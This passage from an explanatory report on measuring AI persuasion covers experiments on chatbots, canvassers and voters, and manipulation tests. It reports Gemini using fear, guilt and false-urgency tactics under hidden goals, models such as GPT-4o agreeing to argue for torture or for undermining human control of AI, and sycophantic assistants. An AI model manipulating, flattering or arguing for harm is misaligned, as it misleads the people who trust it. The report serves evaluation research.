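The claim that AI is "nearly three times" or "more than three times" as effective as professional fundraisers is based on a difference of 11 to 15 pence per person. The ratio is much less certain than the difference. On the June figures, the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence. At 12.8 pence, Claude's 17.2 would be only about a third larger, and at zero the ratio would be undefined. The interval for the difference, 6.4 to 15.1 pence, is well above zero.

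A charity also would not necessarily receive three times as much money, because the ratio compares increases over the control group and leaves out what people would have given anyway. If the control group gave 40 pence on average, the June estimates imply that people would give about 46 pence after talking to a canvasser and 57 pence after talking to Claude, which is 23 per cent more.

Compared with the canvassers, Claude raised the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 pence. The first comparison is more reliable because it covers everyone in the two groups, which random assignment made alike. The second covers only donors, and those who donated after talking to Claude may differ from those who donated after talking to a canvasser.

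The canvassers also had to type to strangers, whereas fundraisers usually meet people in person. The firm's past donors had given an average of about £36.50 each, while participants were deciding what to do with a pound they had just received. A test with larger or monthly donations from people's own bank accounts could have a different winner.

### From agreement to action

A persuasive conversation about net zero could lead someone to agree more strongly with the policy, say they intend to vote for a party that supports it, sign a petition, or spend their savings on a heat pump. These effects range from stated agreement through intention to action that takes effort or money. One does not necessarily lead to the next, because each has its own obstacles. For example, someone who is convinced about heat pumps may be unable to afford one.

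For elections, the first two steps are support for a candidate and the intention to vote for them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues measured both in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they randomly assigned participants to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Another experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The conversations lasted three to five rounds, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

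Supporters of Donald Trump moved almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). When the researchers asked respondents how they would vote if the election were held that day, about one in 25 in the United States switched, as did about one in ten in Canada and Poland. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, cautioned that voting intentions are not votes. A person who switches in a survey may switch back before polling day or not vote at all.

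Researchers can use petitions to observe an action directly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation. Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

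The first experiment also included more demanding actions. Participants who had talked to a persuasive model donated 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. Participants could also earn money for the organisation by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to a persuasive model made 2.3 more clicks on average. The effect on clicks depended partly on one petition about child poverty and was no longer significant without it.

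The approach that changed opinions most did not have the largest effect on actions. In the first experiment, telling a model to supply information about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the information strategy had the smallest effect on signing of eight strategies, at 16.2 points. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques, had the largest, at 23.7 points.

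Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the effects on opinion and on signing (0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second). With so few conditions, these figures are very imprecise. The standard formula gives 95 per cent intervals of about −0.48 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderate correlation remains possible. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, so a correlation would be hard to detect. The repeated result for the information strategy is better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things.

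Opinions and behaviour may also change in different people. The effects on opinion occurred mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and the effects on behaviour mostly among people who already had. Political scientists call the first persuasion and the second mobilisation, but both count as persuasion under the broad definition used so far.

Suppose half of a group rate a petition at 20 out of 100 and never sign, while the other half rate it at 90 and sign 30 per cent of the time. One model moves the sceptics from 20 to 40. The group's average opinion rises by 10 points, but nobody new signs. Another model doesn't change anyone's opinion but raises the share of supporters who sign to 60 per cent, which increases signing across the whole group by 15 percentage points. An evaluator who asked only about opinions would rate the second model as harmless.

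Most of the evidence on model size, prompting and personalisation comes from studies of opinions, which limits what it can establish about behaviour. A technique that raises stated agreement by two points may have no effect on what people do, or a much larger one. Google DeepMind's studies of manipulation measure behaviour as well as belief.

### How long the effects last

An evaluator who asks for opinions straight after a conversation measures the effect before it has had time to fade. In the *Science* study, GPT-4o's conversations kept 36 per cent of their effect after a month (3.2 of 8.8 points), and its written messages kept 49 per cent. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after more than a month. Vanguard quotes Rand as saying that around half the effect lasted a month in Britain, but in the *Science* study only the figure for written messages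 is that high.

One follow-up at one month cannot show how quickly the remaining effect will fade, because different patterns of decline can give the same result at that point. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, the 3.2 points would fall to about 1.2 after the second month and 0.4 after the third. If people instead forgot most of a conversation in the first week and remembered the rest for years, the effect would stay near 3 points.

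In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants in their expert study to a follow-up survey. This was a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after the conversations with canvassers. The effects had decayed substantially for both AI and human persuaders. The researchers had not preregistered the survey.

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. The researchers could no longer detect an effect, but a smaller one could have remained. In the original experiment, the interval for Claude's effect extended about 6 pence either side of the 17 pence estimate. If a third of that effect had lasted, it would also have been about 6 pence, too small to distinguish reliably from zero even if everyone had answered.

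AI persuasion may have longer-lasting effects on belief in conspiracy theories than on policy views. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, *Science*, 2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 produced lasting reductions in belief in theories about subjects ranging from the moon landings to vaccines. One possible reason is that a person who learns why a particular claim is false has little cause to believe it again, whereas someone who has warmed to a tax proposal will keep hearing arguments against it. The experiments did not directly compare conspiracy beliefs with policy views, and they relied on people's own reports of what they believed.

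How long a persuasive effect has to last depends on the action it is meant to produce. A campaign that talks to voters in September needs the effect to last until the November election, while one that reaches them on election morning needs it to last only until they vote. A fraudster needs it to last only until the victim has transferred the money. A signature or donation remains after the opinion behind it has faded. Finding that only a small effect remains after a month is therefore reassuring about some uses of a persuasive model but irrelevant to others.

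### Missing answers at follow-up

Some participants never answer a follow-up, which affects the estimate in two ways. First, the estimate becomes less precise. If only half of each group answers, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, and by then the effect is also smaller and harder to detect.

The second is bias from uneven dropout. Suppose the true effect after a month is 3 points. In the group that talked to the AI, 30 per cent do not return, and because the AI annoyed many of them, their opinions are on average 3 points less favourable than those of the people who return. In the control group, the people who drop out are no different from those who stay. The average for the people who return in the AI group is then too high by 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 points, so the measured effect is 3.9 points. The same error would matter much less for an immediate effect of 9 points.

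Estimates of how much of an effect remains can be wrong even without this bias. The people who answer a follow-up may have been easier to persuade than the rest, so researchers should divide the later effect by the immediate effect on those same people. For GPT-4o, the immediate effect was 8.8 points among participants who answered the follow-up and 8.4 among all participants. Dividing the later effect of 3.2 points by 8.4 would have given 38 per cent instead of 36, a small error in this case.

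Researchers can also calculate how much missing answers could change a result. In the expert study, between 3.5 and 5.0 per cent of participants left before giving their final answers, and in the first two experiments the losses were higher among those who talked to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated *Lee bounds*, the lowest and highest effects compatible with the dropout. The method trims the group that lost fewer people until both groups have the same response rate, once by discarding its most favourable answers and once by discarding its least favourable. The AI's lead remained above zero even at the lower bound. The method assumes that being in one group rather than the other affects dropout in only one direction, so that it doesn't make some people more likely to stay and others more likely to leave. After several months, when many more people may be missing, the bounds can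 become too wide to be useful.

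## Testing for harmful manipulation

A model can be equally persuasive whether it informs people or frightens them. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to examine what the model wrote and then find out whether the manipulative parts affected how persuasive it was.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind attempted both in nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, published in March 2026. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India, and each experiment covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country.

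### Two sets of instructions and a set of cards

Suppose Gareth takes part in the British finance experiment. He believes he is testing an investment platform, and he has an imaginary £1,000 to divide between a fund of 500 large companies and a riskier fund of young technology firms. After he makes a first choice, software randomly assigns him to one of three conditions:

- *Explicit steering.* The system prompt gives the model a hidden goal, such as moving Gareth's money into the riskier fund, and tells it to use particular manipulative tactics.
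- *Non-explicit steering.* The model has a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The prompt also tells it not to invent information or deceive him.
- *Flip cards.* Gareth doesn't talk to an AI. He turns over six cards, three praising one fund and three criticising the other.

The cards are also one-sided, so comparing them with a conversation shows what effect the AI has beyond that of a biased leaflet. Comparing the two AI conditions shows the added effect of instructing the AI to manipulate, which an ordinary persuasion experiment cannot show.

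The policy and health experiments followed the same plan. In the policy experiments, participants considered proposals from their own country, such as ending tax breaks for private schools in Britain. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which was stronger but had more side effects or less evidence of safety.

### Four measures

Akbulut and colleagues recorded two changes of belief and two kinds of action. People who started neutral or on the side the model or cards argued for had a *strengthened belief* if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side had a *flipped belief* if they crossed the midpoint.

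An *in-principle commitment* cost participants nothing. It meant agreeing to sign a petition in the policy experiments, and asking to consult an adviser in the investment and supplement experiments. A *monetary commitment* meant donating some of a bonus payment, investing an extra bonus in the chosen strategy, or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers told participants afterwards that the charities and supplements did not exist.

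The results are odds ratios, and the published counts show how they arise. In the finance experiments, 316 people in the explicit steering condition strengthened their belief and 328 did not. Among those who saw the cards, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is

(316/328) / (99/489) ≈ 4.76

and its 95 per cent interval is

exp(ln 4.76 ± 1.96 × √(1/316 + 1/328 + 1/99 + 1/489)), or about 3.65 to 6.21.

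The share of people who strengthened their belief was 49 per cent against 17 per cent, which is roughly three times as many, not almost five times.

### Results for policy, finance and health

The table converts the counts into percentages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened belief | 47 | 55* | 56* |
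| Flipped belief | 31 | 46* | 49* |
| Signed petition | 34 | 39* | 40* |
| Donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| **Finance:** strengthened belief | 17 | 42* | 49* |
| Flipped belief | 35 | 62* | 65* |
| Asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Invested bonus | 52 | 60* | 62* |
| **Health:** strengthened belief | 58 | 50* | 59 |
| Flipped belief | 46 | 41 | 55* |
| Asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

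The AI had its largest effects on beliefs about finance, and in every subject it changed actions less than beliefs. Some of the actions are also hard to interpret. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so part of the rise in signatures comes from more people ending up on the side the model argued for. Participants who asked for a professional adviser may have been cautious rather than manipulated.

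In the health experiments, the AI given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs (odds ratio 0.73, 0.58 to 0.93). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants found it dull, rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and said it repeated itself more.

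The cards were also unusually persuasive in the health experiments, where they were reviews by other users. One reviewer reported being "out cold in 15 minutes" after taking a sleeping tablet. The finance cards gave the views of anonymous analysts. An AI that is equally persuasive on both subjects would have a lower odds ratio in health, because it is compared with more persuasive cards.

This matters for King's summary that the AI was least effective on health. But among people who talked to the AI that was told to manipulate, the share who strengthened their belief was highest in health and lowest in finance. These raw shares are no fairer a comparison, since people might change their minds more readily about an unfamiliar supplement than about a national policy. Separating the two explanations would require either another group that saw no arguments or the same kind of cards for every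 subject.

### More manipulation, but little more persuasion

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model read every reply in the policy experiments and look for eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on sources such as the news media, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A reply with at least one cue counted once, regardless of severity.

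When told to manipulate, Gemini used a manipulative cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies. When given only a goal, it did so in 8.8 per cent. A company could therefore cause some manipulation just by telling a model to sell something.

Instructing the model to manipulate more than tripled the cue rate, but the share of flipped beliefs in the policy experiments rose only from 46 to 49 per cent. Across all three subjects, the instruction made a significant difference in three of twelve comparisons: strengthened belief in finance, and both belief measures in health. The researchers counted cues in real conversations only for policy, so it is unclear whether cues explain those three differences.

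Akbulut and colleagues fairly conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, but manipulation may still increase efficacy. The three-point rise in flipped policy beliefs has a 95 per cent interval from about −3 to +9 points, and in all twelve comparisons the share was at least slightly higher when the model was told to manipulate. Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,570 people per condition who started on the opposing side. Fewer than half of the policy participants started on that side, so each condition would need about 3,500 people, almost as many as took part in all three policy experiments.

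A smaller trial had a similar result. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025), 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with the help of an AI. An agent with a hidden objective swayed them as effectively as one that also used established psychological tactics. This trial, too, may have had too few participants to detect a moderate difference.

Some tactics may backfire. In the Google experiments, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on outside sources. But the researchers did not randomly assign these tactics. The model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, which would make the tactic look less effective than it was. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations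 they tested.

Asking users what they thought of the chatbot would not have revealed the manipulation. In the policy experiments, participants rated Gemini almost equally helpful when it was given only a goal (4.25 out of 5) and when it was told to manipulate (4.24).

### Differences between countries

Indian participants' outcomes differed significantly from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but made commitments more often. British and American participants differed from each other in five of twelve comparisons, according to the paper's table of results, though its text gives a different count.

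Akbulut and colleagues infer that a test in one country may not predict manipulation in another. Their analysis gives this only limited support because it combines all three conditions, including the cards. If Indians donate more often both after reading the cards and after talking to the AI, the countries differ in generosity towards the charities on offer, not in susceptibility to AI. The analysis should instead compare how much the AI adds to the effect of the cards in each country. The policies also differed, since Indian participants discussed farm subsidies and the minimum wage while Americans discussed public broadcasting and healthcare. It would still be unwise to assume that results from Britain apply in India, but these comparisons don't show how inaccurate that assumption would be.

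### Can an AI judge recognise manipulation?

A model counted the cues, so the cue rates depend on its accuracy. It was right on 94.8 per cent of clear examples labelled by outside experts, but agreed with human raters on only 57.3 per cent of a harder set, which contained many borderline replies and no clearly non-manipulative ones.

People disagree about such cases too. "Your children will live with the consequences" could be an appeal to guilt or a reasonable point about the climate. In a small further check, the experts agreed slightly more with the AI judge than with lay raters, but agreed little with either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with lay raters.

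Even occasional false alarms matter when manipulation is rare. The judge's published scores on the clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of those without manipulation. If it made the same errors in the experiments, the true cue rates would be about 29 per cent instead of 30.3, and about 5 per cent instead of 8.8. The gap between the two conditions would remain, but the lower rate would fall by almost half. If a developer set a threshold near 5 per cent, a measured rate close to it could consist mostly of the judge's mistakes.

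### Testing without human participants

Researchers cannot ethically measure how many volunteers a model can persuade to join a terrorist group. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether a model will attempt such persuasion. The test, called the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

The test covers 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost anyone would call harmful, such as torture or human trafficking. The system prompt instructs the tested model to persuade a user of the statement. A second model, GPT-4o by default, plays a user who starts out disagreeing, with a belief in the statement of at most 20 out of 100. Another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each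 reply tries to persuade the user, and a smaller model identifies refusals.

The test counts every attempt to persuade, whether or not it works and whether the argument is honest or manipulative. Every model tested in 2025 argued for all the harmless statements, which is no cause for concern. The test identifies harm by the conclusion a model argues for, rather than by its tactics as Google's cue count does. If a model argues in favour of torture, an evaluator doesn't need to decide whether the argument was manipulative. Because the prompt tells the model to persuade, the test measures whether it refuses a harmful request, not whether it would manipulate anyone unprompted.

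In 2025, many models agreed to argue for harmful acts. GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 clearly harmful statements, although it refused every request for direct help with those acts. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in about 30 per cent of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always declined. Developers had apparently trained some models to refuse to help with a crime but not to refuse to recommend it to someone else.

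FAR.AI reported the results to the companies. According to its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 available later that year made far fewer attempts. The improvement did not last at Google. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that attempt rates were near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but about 90 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google used in its own experiments.

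That 90 per cent also depends on the settings, as it applies when Gemini 3 Pro does little reasoning before it replies. With more reasoning, the rate fell to about 25 per cent. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one of which told the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it", gave a rate of 75 per cent. The rate rose and fell across successive versions of Gemini Pro with no clear trend, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

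A full run of the test takes about 10 minutes on a developer's servers or 30 minutes on the evaluator's own hardware. Inspect Evals' guide to a public version, *APE*, shows how to run it with a single command and how to replace the simulated user or the judge.

The judge has an easier task than Google's, because recognising an attempt to persuade is simpler than recognising manipulation. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84 per cent of all messages and 77 per cent of those about clearly harmful acts. It could not grade the strength of an attempt. When Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at one of a hundred levels of intensity, chosen at random, the judge identified the level correctly about 2 per cent of the time.

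### What simulated users distort

The choice of model to simulate the user can change how the tested model behaves. GPT-4o refused to argue for 28 per cent of the clearly harmful statements when another GPT-4o played the user, but 19 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy test with simulated participants, so their results can be compared with those from real people.

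| Replies with a manipulative cue | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| AI with a goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation ranked the two conditions correctly but more than doubled both rates. If a developer had set an alert threshold of 15 per cent for a model given only a goal, Gemini would have crossed it in simulation and stayed below it with people. The researchers think simulated participants converse differently from real ones. Some simulated participants had instructions to resist and challenge the model, which could provoke more pressure. But the researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read its replies, so the simulated participants' behaviour may not explain the whole gap.

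The distortion is worse when an evaluator asks simulated users whether they have changed their minds. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a persuader that said only "this proposition is true", or "false", at every turn. This moved an ordinary simulated user about 8 points further on a 100-point scale than real arguments from GPT-5 did. Among six persuaders ranked by their effect on that user, the repeating persuader came second, ahead of four leading models. It came last against a different simulator, which tracks related beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. The choice of simulator can therefore determine which model looks most dangerous.

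A simulation can match people's average opinion and still misrepresent how they are persuaded. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had six models imitate 391 British participants who had read online comments on subjects such as universal basic income. When given each person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no significant bias in their average final opinion. But the simulated opinions changed more often than the real ones, and by smaller amounts, and the models did not correctly identify which comments people had found convincing. The simulations failed when the models were not given the real starting opinions.

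For manipulation in particular, simulated users may overlook the tactics that matter. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans? (2026)* reports that models agreed only slightly with people about which arguments change minds, and gave too little weight to emotional appeals. Two of the most common cues in Google's experiments were emotional appeals, to fear and to guilt.

### Cost, speed and validity

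Kowal and colleagues compare several kinds of persuasion test and note that the most realistic are the most expensive. The table also includes AI judges that read real conversations, a method Google used in its experiments.

| Test | Cost and speed | Best suited to measuring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People talk to the model | Slow, with thousands of paid participants | Changes in belief and behaviour | Ethics exclude the most harmful subjects |
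| People read finished messages | Cheaper and simpler to run | The effect of a single text | The model cannot respond to the reader |
| AI judge reads real conversations | Quick once the conversations exist | Obvious manipulative cues | Unreliable on borderline cases |
| Simulated user, AI judge counts attempts | Minutes for hundreds of subjects | Willingness to argue for harmful conclusions | Rates vary with the simulated user and prompt |
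| Simulated user reports its own belief | Equally quick | Rough comparisons, if checked against people | Can rank persuaders wrongly |

A developer could run the quick tests on every version of a model and run experiments with people only on versions that score badly. This works for refusals, because a model that suddenly agrees to argue for terrorism needs attention whatever its effect on people. It works less well for efficacy, because a model with a low cue rate can still have a large effect, which only an experiment with people would reveal. In the finance experiments, the AI that was not instructed to manipulate still flipped 62 per cent of opposing beliefs, compared with 35 per cent for the cards.

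## From paid experiments to deployed chat products

Almost all the persuasive effects described so far were measured in people who had agreed to join a study and were paid to finish it. These results can overstate the effect of a chatbot on a campaign's website, because the campaign has to attract its own users and most of the people it reaches will never send the chatbot a message. For general assistants such as ChatGPT, experiments may instead understate the effect. Hundreds of millions of people already use these assistants, often for months, and an experiment with one short conversation could miss much of their influence.

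### From one conversation to a population

Suppose a net zero campaign sends a link to its chatbot to a million people, including Gareth. Five per cent of them start a conversation (the take-up), and 60 per cent of those stay to the end. The conversation moves the people who finish it by 8 points, and 40 per cent of that effect remains a month later. The average effect across everyone reached is then

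0.05 × 0.60 × 8 × 0.40 = 0.096 points

Of the million people, 30,000 finish the conversation, and a month later they are on average 3.2 points more favourable to net zero. The other 970,000 have not changed their views. If the million are a fifth of the electorate, the average shift across all voters is about 0.02 points.

The 40 per cent is realistic, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained after a month. The take-up is much harder to guess. AISI cautions that the most persuasive conversations in its study were long and full of information, and that it is unclear to what extent people would choose to have such conversations outside a survey experiment.

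Doubling take-up changes the result as much as doubling the persuasive effect, but take-up is usually easier to double. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If the campaign trained its model until the effect rose from 8 points to 10, the average would rise only to 0.12 points. If 30 per cent of recipients read an email that moved its readers by 4 points, the average would be 0.48 points, assuming the same persistence.

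### People who choose to talk

The multiplication is correct only if 8 points is the effect on people who choose to talk to the chatbot and finish the conversation. An experiment measures the effect on people who are paid to talk to it, and they may be easier or harder to persuade.

The estimated effect of the same model can differ by a factor of five depending on who opens the link from a net zero campaign. If they mostly support net zero already, they might start at 90 out of 100 and move by only 3 points, so the average shift across everyone reached would be 0.036 points. If they are undecided and want to know what the policy would cost them, they might move by 15 points, and the average would be 0.18.

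The calculation also assumes that people who leave early do not change their views. If the 40 per cent who leave had moved by 4 points, the average would be 0.032 higher. It would be lower if the chatbot had annoyed them into opposing the policy.

### What it costs to start a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) first ran a survey experiment comparing a chatbot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that American states charge their residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and five weeks later the effect had fallen to about 5 points.

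The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms. The first advertisement, which offered no payment, cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Including five cents of computing per conversation, each conversation cost $3.68. If each has a 5 per cent chance of winning a voter's lasting support, the cost per persuaded voter is $3.68/0.05, or about $74.

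A second advertisement offered people $1 to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. Even with payment, about 1.2 per cent started a conversation, and more than a quarter of those left after one message. If only 73 in every 8,253 people completed the net zero conversation, the average effect would fall from 0.096 points to about 0.03.

To compare these costs with ordinary campaigning, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect measured in a survey would remain when people saw an unskippable YouTube advertisement in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent, with a range from 1 to 60. The researchers used the lowest figure, which reduces a lasting effect of 5 percentage points to 0.05 points. At five cents per view, persuading one voter then costs $100.

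The last column below recalculates the costs on the assumption that videos and chatbots both keep 14 per cent of their survey effect.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter, as published | Cost if both keep 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
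| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The published comparison favours chatbots because it discounts the video's effect by 99 per cent and doesn't discount the chatbot's at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and they report that Prolific participants engaged more with the chatbot than Meta users did. Applying the same discount to both may understate the chatbot's effect, since someone who chose to start a conversation probably pays more attention than someone waiting for a video to end. But at the experts' median estimate, the video costs $7 per persuaded voter, so it would be cheaper even if the chatbot's effect weren't discounted.

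Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so paying all of them to talk to a chatbot would gain roughly 5,500 supporters. YouTube estimates that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, though they expected this to change if models improved and people became easier to reach.

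Chen and colleagues partly justify their steep discount for video with research on traditional campaigning. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on contact such as home visits, phone calls and letters. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels give less guidance, and some early contact had effects that faded before election day. These results don't apply directly to a long conversation that someone has chosen to have, but they make it risky to assume that a message will persuade voters in November because it persuaded survey participants in the spring.

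### Declared intentions and rival messages

In most experiments participants aren't told that the model is trying to persuade them, but a campaign's chatbot usually carries the campaign's name. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested the effect of telling people. When participants read on a card that the chatbot was intended to persuade them, the average shift fell from about 13 points to 6.3. A card that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no difference. Participants who knew the chatbot's purpose did not leave sooner, and after the two compulsory rounds they wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they seem to have argued back or discounted what they read. In the net zero example, halving the effect would also halve the population average, to 0.048 points.

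Disclosure does not remove the effect, though. Voters in Lin and colleagues' election experiments also knew the AI's aim, and their opinions still moved.

An opposing campaign can also run a chatbot. If it reaches the same people with a 4 per cent take-up and all other figures are the same, it moves the average 0.077 points in the other direction, and the net zero campaign's gain falls to 0.019 points. Experiments in which each person hears only one side do not measure this offsetting effect.

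A rival can also attack the chatbot itself. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who had read stronger warnings that ChatGPT was politically biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. Their willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions was also 0.20 standard deviations lower. Such attacks can therefore reduce how many people use a chatbot as well as the effect of each conversation.

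Finally, a chatbot may replace something that would also have persuaded people. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that chatbots should be compared with what the campaign would otherwise have done, which might be an email, a doorstep visit or nothing. He adds that far fewer people may be willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for five or ten minutes than to watch a 30-second advertisement. A campaign that moved its whole budget from video to chatbots could therefore persuade fewer people, even if each conversation were more persuasive than each video.

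### Repeated use, trust and companionship

General assistants already have the audience that a campaign has to pay to reach. A person may ask an assistant about work in the morning and about a quarrel with their sister in the evening, and both conversations can affect how readily that person accepts what it says about politics the next day.

Repeated exposure can matter in two ways. Small effects may accumulate, and each conversation may become more effective as trust grows. Suppose the assistant moves a user by e points each month, and a share r of any accumulated effect survives to the next month. After many months, the total approaches

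e / (1 − r)

With a monthly effect of 0.5 points, the total approaches 0.83 points if persistence is 40 per cent and 5 points if it is 90 per cent. The formula assumes that the tenth month adds as much as the first, but it could add less or more. Claude became less persuasive during the quiz in which it competed with paid human persuaders, whereas a user who finds an assistant reliable may question it less over time.

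Three longer trials give some evidence on trust. In the five-day trial of relationship advice by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, participants in every group rated the model as more competent and useful each day, felt closer to it and reported taking more of its advice. Personalisation had little effect on most of these changes. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. But every group used an AI, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the conversations from other changes over the week, such as growing used to the daily questions.

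In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Over three weeks, 1,364 participants either talked every other day to an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, or had no AI. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming AI than with the neutral one, even though the AI did not remember earlier conversations.

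A companion that people turn to more often has more opportunities to influence them. But the trial provides only indirect evidence about persuasion, because it did not test whether participants became easier to persuade about policies.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that repeated use can change a belief. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to different versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

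After the month, belief that AI is really conscious was 4.9 points higher among people who had talked to the warmer versions than among those who had talked to the colder ones. The design did not require the model to argue for that belief. In a separate group that had just one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.9 points and could have been due to chance, though the conversation might have had an effect that faded before the final survey. A standard persuasion experiment might have missed the 4.9-point difference because it stops after one conversation and asks only about the subject the model was told to argue for.

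Kirk and colleagues also found that the warmer models made people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and increased their wish for future AI companionship by a similar amount. People at first found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Outside a paid trial, some users would presumably stop when the novelty wore off, while those who had become attached would stay. In this trial 89 per cent completed the month, but this is weak evidence of how many would have done so unpaid.

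Stored memory made little difference to most outcomes in this trial, but it lasted only four weeks, and a deployed product can keep years of personal history.

### Assistants with no instruction to persuade

A model can move opinion without having a hidden goal. Its training data, its post-training or a line in its system prompt may lead it to describe one party's policies more favorably than another's, and users may take that description for a neutral summary.

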